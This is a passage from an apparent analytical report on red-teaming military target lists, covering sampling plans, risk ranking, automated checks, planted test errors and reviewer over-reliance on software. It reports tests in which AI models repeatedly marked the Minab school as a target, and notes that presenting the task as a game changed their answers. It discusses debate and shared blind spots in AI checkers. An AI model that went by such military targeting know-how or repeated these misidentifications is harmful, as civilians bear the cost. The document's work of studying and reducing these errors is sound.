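A command could easily adopt a sampling table that tolerates too many errors for a target list. For batches of 401 to 10,000 items, the Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) prescribes a first sample of 34. The inspector accepts the batch if none is defective and rejects it if four or more are. With one, two or three defects, the inspector draws another 34 and accepts the batch if the total is no more than three. The plan is meant to reject batches with 10% or more defects nine times in ten. The invented list, with 1% errors, would pass more than 99 times in 100.

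Zero tolerance in the sample does not amount to zero tolerance on the list either. Quality Digest cautions against assuming that plans which reject on one defect protect the customer better, and the invented list bears this out. A rule that rejects on any error in a sample of 50 lets it through 60% of the time, whereas a rule that tolerates one error in a sample of 300 lets it through only 15% of the time. (Staff would of course strike off the one error they found.)

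Every plan of this kind accepts some level of error. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls the agreed maximum share of faulty items in a batch the acceptance quality level, and factories write it into contracts. Few commanders would want to sign off on an acceptable share of wrongly listed homes. A rule that allows no errors in a sample of 50 lets them avoid stating a figure, but the sample size still implies one.

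Large samples also lead to more full checks. A sample of 258 would fail a list with a single error about a quarter of the time, and the staff would then have to check every entry to remove one. Sparing that one building plainly justifies the work, but a headquarters short of reviewers will still be tempted to shrink the sample until lists stop failing.

For software that produces nominations all day, a better model is the continuous plan in the same military standard. Under this Department of Defense plan, inspectors examine every unit at the start of production and switch to sampling only after a set number of consecutive units without a defect. They return to full inspection if a sampled unit is faulty, if production stops for more than three operating days, or if conditions are no longer stable. For a targeting system, a software update, a new district, a mass evacuation or a lower threshold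 would count as an unstable condition. Under that rule, each reported change to Lavender's threshold would have returned every name to individual review.

A short run of nominations without an error is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors in its first 100 nominations, but only about a one-in-twenty chance of making none in its first 300.

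Makers of military equipment do not regard any of this as the best way to get good parts. The stated aim of the standard, *DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product*, is to move suppliers from detecting defects towards preventing them. For target lists, the equivalent is correcting the old records and bad signatures that produce the errors.

### Ranking entries by risk

Random sampling is an inefficient way to remove errors, because most of the files it selects are sound. Reviewers can do better if something in a file indicates that it is more likely than others to be wrong, or that a mistake would be worse. Five things are worth scoring:

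- The age of the evidence for the target's present use, counted from the last observation and not from the last review.
- Whether the claim of military use goes back to a single source.
- The distance to the nearest school, clinic, aid office or other civilian site, taken from registers outside the target database.
- Whether the nomination depends on a proxy signature.
- The expected harm if the entry is wrong.

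The number of civilians who would be present if a listing were wrong can change the order of review considerably. If a building has a 1% chance of being wrongly listed and would hold 100 civilians in that case, its expected toll is one. A house with a 5% chance and two occupants has an expected toll of 0.1, so the building should be reviewed first even though the house is five times as likely to be wrongly listed. The reviewer should not take the number of civilians from the target file, because a mistaken file may count the children in a school as soldiers.

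Suppose the riskiest 200 entries on the invented list contain 8 of the 10 errors (the errors need not share a signature), and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the files they examine.

| Entries examined | Errors among them | Removed | Left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 200 | 2 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Riskiest 200 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Of the 4.4 errors left after a ranked review, reviewers looked at and missed 2.4, and the other 2 are in the 800 files they never opened. A ranked review removes four times as many errors as a review of the same number of randomly chosen files, and 80% as many as a full review in a fifth of the hours. All these figures are averages.

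These figures also depend on how good the ranking is, and nobody has published data on which features of a file best predict a wrong target. If the 200 targets ranked riskiest included only 4 errors, reviewers would remove 2.8, twice as many as with a random selection, and leave 7.2. A command would have to start with its officers' judgement and adjust the scores as it learned of errors.

Ranking targets by importance gives a very different order. One of +972 Magazine's sources, who defended the reliance on Lavender, said it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a target only if he was a senior commander. With junior militants, he said, one accepted the machine's margin of error. This is sensible for avoiding wasted effort on minor targets, but it is close to the reverse of what is needed for finding mistakes. Another officer said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives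 before the war and did not know who they were, so the 20-second reviews went to the names with the least intelligence behind them.

### Why some checks must stay random

A ranking built from the target database can miss the same errors as the list. Staff had reviewed the entry for the school at Minab several times, so a program that measured an entry's age from its last review would have marked it as current. In the Belgrade case, the officer's estimate of the location was recent, and the databases showed no embassy nearby. Either building could have ranked too low for anyone to examine its entry.

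Randomly checking low-ranked entries can show whether the ranking works, but it takes many lists. Suppose the team adds 40 random files from the 800 it would otherwise skip. If the ranking works and those 800 hold 2 errors, reviewers will usually find nothing. If the ranking is worthless and they hold 8, the 40 checks still have only about a one in four chance of exposing an error. The difference shows over ten similar lists, where reviewers should find fewer than one error in total if the ranking works and nearly three if it doesn't.

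Reviewing forty extra files takes 80 hours. If the team has no spare hours and takes the time from the riskiest 200 instead, it misses up to one error per list that it would otherwise have caught. That is a large loss in exchange for information, and a command might reasonably accept it in quiet months and review fewer extra files during the first days of a war. If it reviewed none, the staff would have no way to notice that the scores had stopped working.

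Random checks also make the ranking harder to game. Analysts who learn that single-source files attract a reviewer may add a second reference that repeats the first, which moves their nominations down the review order, but they can't use this to avoid a random check. When a low-ranked entry turns out to be wrong, the reviewers should find out why the score missed it and search the list for others with the same feature.

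### Whether a sample can satisfy the duty to verify

The obvious legal objection to reviewing only a sample is that the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets applies to each one, so carefully reviewing 200 buildings does not protect a family in the 743rd. A factory can accept a few bad parts in a batch because the buyer can return them, but a strike on the wrong building cannot be undone.

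The objection holds for sampling that replaces individual verification, which is what +972 Magazine's sources describe. One source said the protocol was to go ahead without being certain about a particular name, because the machine was right often enough overall. That position has some merit. Officer B., who had used the system, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and Wolf accepts that identification is always a matter of probability, even when the target wears a uniform. If software were right 99% of the time, a hurried officer might do no better.

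But an average error rate leaves out what the staff could know about a particular target. On the invented list the overall error rate is 1%, but it is 4% among the riskiest 200 targets and 0.25% among the rest. An officer who can see that a file rests on one old report is not entitled to treat it as average. And if a ten-minute look at a map would reveal a school, that check remains feasible however well the software did on other buildings.

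Industrial practice supports sampling in fewer cases than it seems to. NIST lists three situations that call for it: the test destroys the item, inspecting everything costs too much, or it takes too long. Checking a target file destroys nothing, so only cost and time can justify skipping one. Military buyers may also refuse to sample where a defect could hurt someone. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, an equipment specification, requires inspectors to check every item for "critical characteristics", those whose failure would probably endanger the people who use or maintain it, and to check other characteristics on samples. Target review could be divided the same way, with staff verifying the current use of every building and the red team spending its two-hour challenge on the riskiest entries and a random few.

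Sampling used in this way has a good legal basis. Wolf treats measuring how often a set of traits produces false positives as the first precaution available to a force that selects people by those traits, because the error rate determines what else the law requires. On a list of 1,000, a measure that halves the errors spares 100 people if two in ten nominations are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong, and then the military disadvantage may outweigh the benefit. If the error rate is high enough and human operators do not correct the errors, the whole method could become an indiscriminate attack. Ranking fits the same reasoning because it directs limited review hours to where they are likely to spare the most civilians.

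This gives commands an incentive not to sample. A command that finds a 10% error rate has reason to do much more checking, while one that never samples can say it knew of no problem. Under Wolf's argument, that is a poor defence, because measuring the error rate is itself a precaution and takes few resources compared with the strikes.

Because only feasible precautions are required, a commander can defend having a red team challenge 200 of 1,000 targets if the other 800 had ordinary verification and doing more that week was not practicable. That defence is weaker for fixed sites that can wait. Wolf notes that even when a precaution is too burdensome to require, the attack must still meet the basic rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets and on proportionality.

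The records should distinguish targets that the red team examined from those it did not. If a list passes its sample and every card on the board is then marked "red team: passed", the officer approving a strike on a building will assume that someone has examined it. In this case, 800 of the 1,000 cards should be marked "not examined".

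## Using software to challenge the list

Software could check the 800 entries that the red team has no time to open. A program can compare every file with a map overnight, treating each one the same way. The table lists four kinds of automated check, from simplest to most ambitious.

| Check | Errors it can find | Data it needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on age and distance | Stale intelligence; civilian objects wrongly listed | Dates of observations; registers of protected sites | Age alerts reportedly in use before Minab; Palantir has built a distance check |
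| Image comparison | Stale intelligence, if the change is visible | Two dated images of the site | Reportedly available to US reviewers on request |
| Classifiers for protected objects | Misidentification; civilian objects wrongly listed | Labelled images of schools, hospitals, emblems and civilians | Developed and demonstrated |
| Language-model critics | All four, in principle | The whole file, with its sources, and material from outside it | Maven has related functions; a true critic is only a proposal |

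### Flagging old records and nearby schools

The simplest rule flags an entry when a date in its record is older than a set limit. Staff preparing the strikes on Iran reportedly had such alerts and dismissed them. Part of the problem may be that the alert looks the same for every old entry. If 3% of sites pass to civilian use each year, as assumed earlier, the chance that an entry is wrong rises from 3% one year after the last observation to 14% after five. A rule could show a warning at one year and place an automatic hold at five, so that serious cases stand out from routine ones.

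The best-documented distance rule is Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which requires operators to search for civilian buildings such as schools, hospitals and housing around a proposed target. Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer, explained the check in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The program always searches the global no-strike list, and the command chooses the radius, the other data sets and how many times to run the check.

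The share of targets flagged depends heavily on the search radius. Suppose a city has two protected sites per square kilometre, scattered at random. The chance of finding at least one within r kilometres of a target is 1 − e^(−2πr²), so a search within 100 metres flags about 6% of targets, within 250 metres about 32%, and within 500 metres about 79%. An officer with too many flags can shrink the radius, and nobody reading the finished list would know. The red team should therefore control the setting instead of the staff who want the list approved.

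Palantir designed the check to find civilians near a target. If a school is itself on the target list, the distance to the nearest school is zero, so a command could use the same search to catch the error by treating any match within, say, 30 metres as an objection to the target's status. This works only if the school is in the data, and the no-strike list may well have lacked the one at Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing the anomalies.

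Palantir also sees potential in using phone locations, social media and photographs from aid groups to supplement the no-strike list, which can be out of date. Phone data would add little when checking people whom software had nominated because of their phone habits. It could also mislead where few phones are present or connected, such as at a school at night or in a country whose government has shut down the network.

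### Comparing images of a site

A program can compare two satellite images and mark what has changed. According to military experts cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, US reviewers who notice an anomaly in the last day or two before a strike would normally send the target for this kind of analysis. The experts did not know whether anyone had requested it for Minab. This practice relies on a person becoming suspicious first, but the program would be most useful on entries that nobody suspects. Running it on the whole list would require computing time, some new imagery, and people's time to check what it flags.

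The comparison works only if the earlier image dates from when analysts gave the site its military code. At Minab, comparing an image from 2019 with one from 2026 might have shown almost nothing new, because the building was a school in both.

Many changes have nothing to do with who uses a building. Shadows move, roofs get repaired, and a navy may put up a wall. A reviewer can treat a reported change as a reason to look again, but not as evidence that the site is now civilian. Treating a report of "no change" as evidence that the site is still military is a worse mistake, since at the invented warehouse it would have made the old depot record look sound.

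Maven's models also highlight changes in the location of objects, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. This helps when a missile launcher has driven off, but it does not show who uses a building.

### Recognising what may not be attacked

A protective classifier is trained to recognise things such as hospitals, ambulances, protective emblems and people surrendering, whereas most military image models are trained to find tanks, lorries and launchers. The Australian company Athena AI has developed software of this kind to help operators recognise protected people and objects before an attack. No independent measurement of its accuracy in combat is public.

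Palantir has demonstrated a similar feature in its Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses. Optional AI scans imagery and documents for signs of civilians. Users confirm or reject each detection, and confirmed ones can feed into the Collateral Concern Check. Much of this information concerns people passing through an area, so it improves the estimate of harm around a target more than it tests the target's status.

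The two kinds of classifier need different confidence thresholds. A program that finds targets wastes less of the analysts' time if it reports only fairly likely targets. A program that looks for hospitals should flag a building with even a 20% chance of being one, because missing a hospital is far worse than checking a building unnecessarily. If it flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that no medical facility is there, since many clinics have no emblem on the roof.

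If software nominates several hundred men to be attacked in their homes, a classifier that recognises houses will correctly flag every entry on the list. The presence of a house matters legally, but it does not help a reviewer tell which men are fighters and which are civilians.

### Language models told to argue against a nomination

A language-model critic would receive a nomination, its underlying reports, and an instruction to make the best case that the nomination is wrong. For the warehouse, it might raise the same objection as the human reviewer and also find the grain merchant's listing. It could read a school's website in Persian, which the red team may have nobody free to do. It is also the only one of the four checks that could look for proxy-signature errors, because it can list innocent reasons for sharing a garage with militia drivers. Someone would still have to find out how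 many other people use the garage.

Language models also invent things, and one told to object will always produce an objection. A military command can limit this by accepting only objections that quote a passage from a dated source. An ordinary program without AI can then check that the passage appears in the source. A person still has to decide whether the passage refers to the right building.

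Khlaaf considers generative AI too flawed for targeting and says its outputs are often only about 50% accurate. Whether such a model could usefully challenge a target list depends on what that figure measures. If half its objections were correct on a list where 1% of entries are wrong, it would be an excellent tool. If it judged half of all entries correctly, it would wrongly flag about 495 of the 990 sound entries on the invented list and be useless. Khlaaf argues more broadly that such models are unlikely to cope with tasks unlike those they were trained on, which are common in war.

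### What has changed since Minab

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the two main updates were a new chapter that covers AI and more attention to reducing civilian harm. The chapter envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require complete autonomy. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

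In June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Stanley, its AI chief, said the network would give commanders faster access to better information while keeping human judgement central. His statement did not mention an agent that would argue against a target.

The changes to Maven come closer to adversarial review. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of them since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg reporting). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Commands have added more open-source intelligence and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

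A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", and that they had already caught some anomalies. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Palantir's Sankar also described AI that double-checks work outside the part of the process his company owns. Neither gave the number of flags, the share that proved correct or the number of errors missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checks work.

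Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so when it correctly flags a wrong code, somebody must change the code at its source. Looking for inconsistencies also won't catch a mistake that all the records copy, so the added open-source material may matter more than the new AI.

### When the checker trusts the same record

An automated check can repeat the mistake it is meant to find if it relies on the same data as the list. In the invented list of 1,000 targets with 10 errors, an independent program that catches 70% of errors leaves 3. If 6 of the 10 errors come from an old record that the program also relies on, it misses those 6 and catches 70% of the other 4, leaving about 7.

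Adding more programs does not solve this. The table assumes that each program catches 70% of the errors it can see, wrongly flags 5% of sound entries, and otherwise errs independently of the others.

| Programs | Sound entries flagged | Errors left if none share a record with the programs | Errors left if 6 of 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 97 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 184 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

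With four programs, people have nearly four times as many wrong flags to clear, and the six shared errors remain on the list. The number of flags is almost the same whether or not the errors are shared, so a commander could not detect the problem from the red team's workload.

Shared mistakes can come from an error in a common database or from different AI models misreading the same evidence in the same way. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes how Vals, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested the second possibility on the Minab school. Researchers took public satellite images from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the base, and asked models to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes. They counted a mistake when a box covered the school or a point fell inside its outline.

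The models came from eight companies, and many of them regularly marked the school as a target, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, gives the count as 22 of 32 trials, or 69%. The count was 23 of 32 when researchers presented the task as a video game. OpenAI's models never marked the school in response to the ordinary request, but three of them did so in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials when the task was presented as a game.

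The zero for OpenAI's models may mean that they declined the task rather than that they recognised a school. A refusal leaves the entry unchecked, and the red team should record that on the entry's card. The wording of the request also affected the answers, so a checker needs testing with several phrasings.

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer can make errors more likely. If Claude marked the school in 69% of independent trials, a majority vote over five trials would mark it 82% of the time. For a model that is wrong 34% of the time, the same vote would reduce the error rate to about 23%. Voting helps with random errors, but it will usually give the wrong answer for a building that most runs misread.

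The Vals test covers one famous building, so it cannot provide a general rate of shared error. It also doesn't test the models as critics, because they were told to find targets. The same models might have noticed the pitch if asked to look for signs of civilian use. An Anthropic spokesperson said the test assessed image recognition, not Claude's competence in any real military operation, but added that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

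Models from several companies can make the same mistake on the same picture, so a second model looking at that picture is a weak check. New evidence makes a checker more independent than a different model does. The school's website or an education register could have corrected any of these models, while another company's model looking at the same roof might have repeated the mistake. Ideally, a command would use a different model with different sources, but if it can have only one of those, it should choose the different sources.

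### People still have to clear the flags

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a program wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 sound entries. If it also flags 7 of the 10 errors, about one in eight of its 57 flags is right. A flag therefore raises the chance that an entry is wrong from 1% to about 12%, which is enough to justify a hold but far from proof.

At two hours each, the 57 flagged entries take about 114 hours to review, compared with 2,000 for the whole list. If reviewers recognise 70% of the errors they see, they remove about 4.9. Ranking by risk removed 5.6 in the earlier example but took 400 hours. If six of the errors come from a record that the program also relies on, however, reviewers spend about 105 hours and remove only 2.

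The savings depend on having reviewers. At nine useful hours a day each, Central Command's civilian-protection team could have cleared the 57 flags in under two days before the cuts. Its one remaining member would need almost 13 days. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence also fell from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). The department stopped developing a database of incidents in which its forces had harmed civilians. Developers could have used those records to learn which mistakes their checks should catch.

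A language model could attach an argument to each flag to help the officer judge it faster. AI-safety researchers have also proposed debate, in which one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person decides. Laboratory experiments with debate have mostly used questions with known answers, such as comprehension tests on a story that the judge has not read. No trial of either method with targeting officers is public.

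Debate would probably help an officer only if there is something to check. In the warehouse case, one model could cite the depot record and the other the merchant's listing, and the officer could check which was newer. With a man nominated for his phone habits, both models might argue from the same phone records, and the officer would learn only which one argued better. In that case, the officer would do better to ask for another observation.

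### The dispute over automated challenge

Supporters see automation as the only way to review lists of this length. Sankar argues that AI makes safety checks and target verification more consistent, and said that one person can now do in four hours what took 50 people two weeks. A defence official told The Intercept that Maven offers civilians a "better layer of protection", as quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The argument has some merit, because at Minab even a crude search of a school register would have been better than no search.

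Critics reply that automated checks move the officer's trust from one program to another. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify and entrench existing targeting failures, as when a fast system reuses an old label. A companion article, *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026), finds that the military has adopted language models far faster than anyone can test them for real use. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, although his figures for Somalia predate the new checks.

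The critics' objection is strongest where software replaces people. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up work while cutting the staff who protected civilians and proposed less dangerous ways to strike. Wes Bryant, who formerly led civilian-harm assessments at the Center, says that it now has almost no influence on operations. Giving 57 software-generated flags to an office without influence does not add a review.

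David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who directed air operations over Afghanistan, welcomes these tools for small wars but not for a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He thinks few civilians would be near invasion fleets and buried command posts. A defence official who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine answered that speed itself increases the risk to civilians, so even a small reduction in that risk would be worth having.

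At the same invented error and false-alarm rates, the program would send people roughly 565 flags from a daily list of 10,000, or 1,130 hours of work. That would occupy 126 reviewers working nine useful hours each, whereas challenging every entry would take more than 2,200 reviewers. Automated checks would therefore let the same staff cover a list about 18 times as long, but staff time would still limit how long the list could be.

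People would be trusting the program on the entries it does not flag, about 943 of the 1,000, because no red-team reviewer would open them. The chance of an error in one of these entries would fall from 1% to 0.3% if the program's mistakes were independent, but only to about 0.8% if six errors came from a record the program also used. An officer cannot tell from the screen which figure applies, so the card should name the sources the program searched and the date of the search instead of showing a green tick.

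The program should also be able to add a hold but never lift one. Then, if it misses a wrong entry, that entry is no more likely to be approved than it would be without the program, provided the staff do not relax their own checks. If the program could clear objections, a mistake it shared with the system that generated the list could override a reviewer who had recognized that a target was a school.

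Palantir builds both the system that organises the nominations and the functions that now recheck them. A red team would gain some independence by choosing its own sources and settings, and by commissioning at least one check from a different supplier. The military would still have to find the defects in its own data.

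## Measuring whether the review catches errors

Counting a red team's objections proves very little about how well it catches errors. A command could use the count to claim that the team has caught some, just as Maven's new functions for rechecking intelligence have reportedly caught some anomalies. But a team that files few objections may have received a clean list or may have barely looked at it. Reviewers who find 7 wrong entries on a list of 1,000 have caught 70% of the errors if the list held 10, but only 10% if it held 70. A high count is no more reassuring, because reviewers who know that someone is counting can file weak objections to raise the total.

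### Four measures and how to read them

The most useful figure is the catch rate, the share of wrong entries that the review finds. It is also the hardest to obtain, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. A command can estimate it by planting errors in the list or by comparing two separate reviews.

The next measure is the share of holds that prove unjustified because the evidence gathered in reply shows the nomination was right. This share depends on how many errors the list contains as well as on the reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors and wrongly hold 2% of sound entries. On a list of 1,000 with 10 errors, they place 7 justified holds and about 20 unjustified ones, so 74% of their holds prove unjustified. On a list of 1,000 with 100 errors, they place 70 justified holds and 18 unjustified ones, so the share is 20%. If a commander demanded 20% on the first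 list, the reviewers would have to object only when they were nearly certain, and they would catch fewer errors.

Time per challenge shows whether the team had enough time to do the work. A drop in the average from two hours to ten minutes means the team has become more efficient if the catch rate stays the same, but if nobody has measured the catch rate, the team may just have stopped searching. The Pentagon says that AskSage, an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. The same cut would reduce a two-hour challenge to less than four minutes. Opinio Juris points out that nobody has independently verified the 97% figure, and that saving time does not in itself improve accuracy.

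The last measure is the share of objections that officers override, meaning they lift the hold without citing evidence that settles the objection. Staff should count objections settled by evidence separately, as answered. If officers override nearly every objection, the hold is only advisory in practice. If they never override one, reviewers may be filing only the objections they expect officers to accept. No particular share is right, so a command should also check later how many of the overridden objections were correct.

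### Planting known errors

Airports have used seeded errors to test baggage screeners for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, a message immediately appears saying that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system and that screeners typically detect 80% to 90% of the images. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

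The practice seems to help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. Other differences between the airports may explain part of the gain.

However, screeners who learn to spot flawed or implausible test images can score well without getting better at finding guns. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

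In undercover tests in 2015, teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosive materials past airport screening 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, so the figure is not directly comparable with a score on planted X-ray images, but it shows why a good score on those images does not prove that the whole system works.

To measure how many errors reviewers catch on a target list, someone outside the red team would write false nominations and place them in the review queue. If reviewers caught 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, and the true rate would probably lie between 56% and 81%. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, and find 7 real errors. The staff would calculate that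 the list had contained about 8 real errors, when it had contained 14.

Genuine mistakes from earlier lists, with the identifying details changed, would make the most realistic tests. But good reviewers search outside the file, and an invented school has no website for them to find. A convincing test therefore needs a real civilian place, and a false nomination of a real school is a dangerous thing to have in a military computer. No armed force has published a procedure for this. A sensible one would include these safeguards:

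- The test entry exists only in a separate review queue, never in the target database.
- It carries a marker that reviewers cannot see, and the software that approves targets or assigns weapons rejects anything with that marker.
- Its coordinates appear on the reviewer's screen, but planners cannot export them.
- The system reveals the test as soon as the reviewer decides, whether the reviewer caught the error or not, and before anyone requests a drone flight or asks another agency for help.
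- An officer outside the red team counts the test entries in and out, and the list does not go to the validating officer until the two numbers match.

Fifty tests at two hours each would take 100 hours of review, so a command would probably run most of them in peacetime. It should not plant errors among urgent targets, because reviewing a planted error could use up the only minutes available to catch a real one.

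### Comparing two separate reviews

The other way to estimate the catch rate uses only real errors. Two reviewers examine the same entries without seeing each other's work. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. If 10 is about half, the list holds about 20:

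estimated errors = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Suppose two reviewers independently check the same target list. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Together they have found 16 different errors, and the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6), so about 4 remain unseen. The reviewers' estimated catch rates are 60% and 50%, or 80% combined. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

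The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the reviewers had found 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimate would have been 24, and if they had found 7, it would have been 17. Staff also have to confirm each error before counting it, because a mistaken objection will usually appear in only one review, which inflates the estimate.

A more serious problem is that the formula works only if the reviewers miss errors independently of each other. Suppose the list has 30 errors, and neither reviewer can find 10 of them because they come from an old record that both trust. If the reviewers do as well as before on the other 20, the estimate is still 20, and the team reports 4 unseen errors when there are 14.

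The estimate will also be too low if some errors are harder to find than others. Both reviewers will tend to find the obvious errors, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof, and miss the subtle ones. If that raised the overlap from 6 to 9, the estimate would fall to about 13. The reviewers would have found 13 errors between them, so they would conclude that they had missed hardly any.

Giving the reviewers different sources reduces their shared blind spots. One might work from classified archives and the other from public maps, registers and websites. They would then tend to find different errors, which pushes the estimate of remaining errors too high, but the command will at least keep looking. If the reviewers relied on the same records, the command should treat the estimate as a minimum.

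### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even a careful reviewer may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wrong entries also make up 1% of the invented list of 1,000.

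*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell a target from other things does not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. Small studies in the collection tended to report larger effects, so the average may be somewhat inflated. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on 60 people searching for rare and common targets. Both explanations could hold, since a reviewer who expects to find nothing may also pay less attention.

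Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce the effect of rarity, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite another team's study in which searching in pairs did reduce the effect, so the evidence on pairs is mixed.

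Becker's team then tested whether scattering known targets through the work would help. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The planted targets improved detection, but mostly of the kind planted. When 80% of the planted targets were of one type, detection of that type rose from 70% to 79%, while detection of the other type rose from 67% to 70%, a change that could easily be due to chance. A command that planted only schools in its test entries might therefore make reviewers better at finding schools but no better at noticing a delivery driver whose phone habits resemble a militia driver's.

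Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result of every search makes the effect of rarity worse, probably because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues improved results by giving feedback only on the planted targets. Reviewers should therefore get prompt feedback on every test entry, but not a stream of messages confirming that sound entries were sound.

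In these experiments, people spent seconds searching each picture, while a full challenge takes hours and includes asking other people for evidence. The findings probably apply more strongly to ten-minute checks and to reviewers clearing flags on a screen than to a full challenge.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers may also trust the software too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

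Participants had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI program's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include rounds in which the program was right. In the researchers' model, the chance of following wrong advice was 8% for a cadet and 18% for a member of the public. Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when told it had been thoroughly tested.

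Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate people's distrust of the program. The 516 rounds analysed for cadets seem to include some where the first answer was already right and there was no reason to change it, because 516 is about the total expected if 236 people each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them.

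The results are encouraging for military education, but they don't show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were also volunteers in one course and did much better in the practice rounds, although the analysis adjusts for that.

The experiment was also easier than target review in two ways. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer usually opens a file that already labels the building a depot. Asking reviewers to describe an image before they see its label would reproduce the safer order. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when a program raises no alarm, which is the main danger with software critics. Reliable software may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by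 Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

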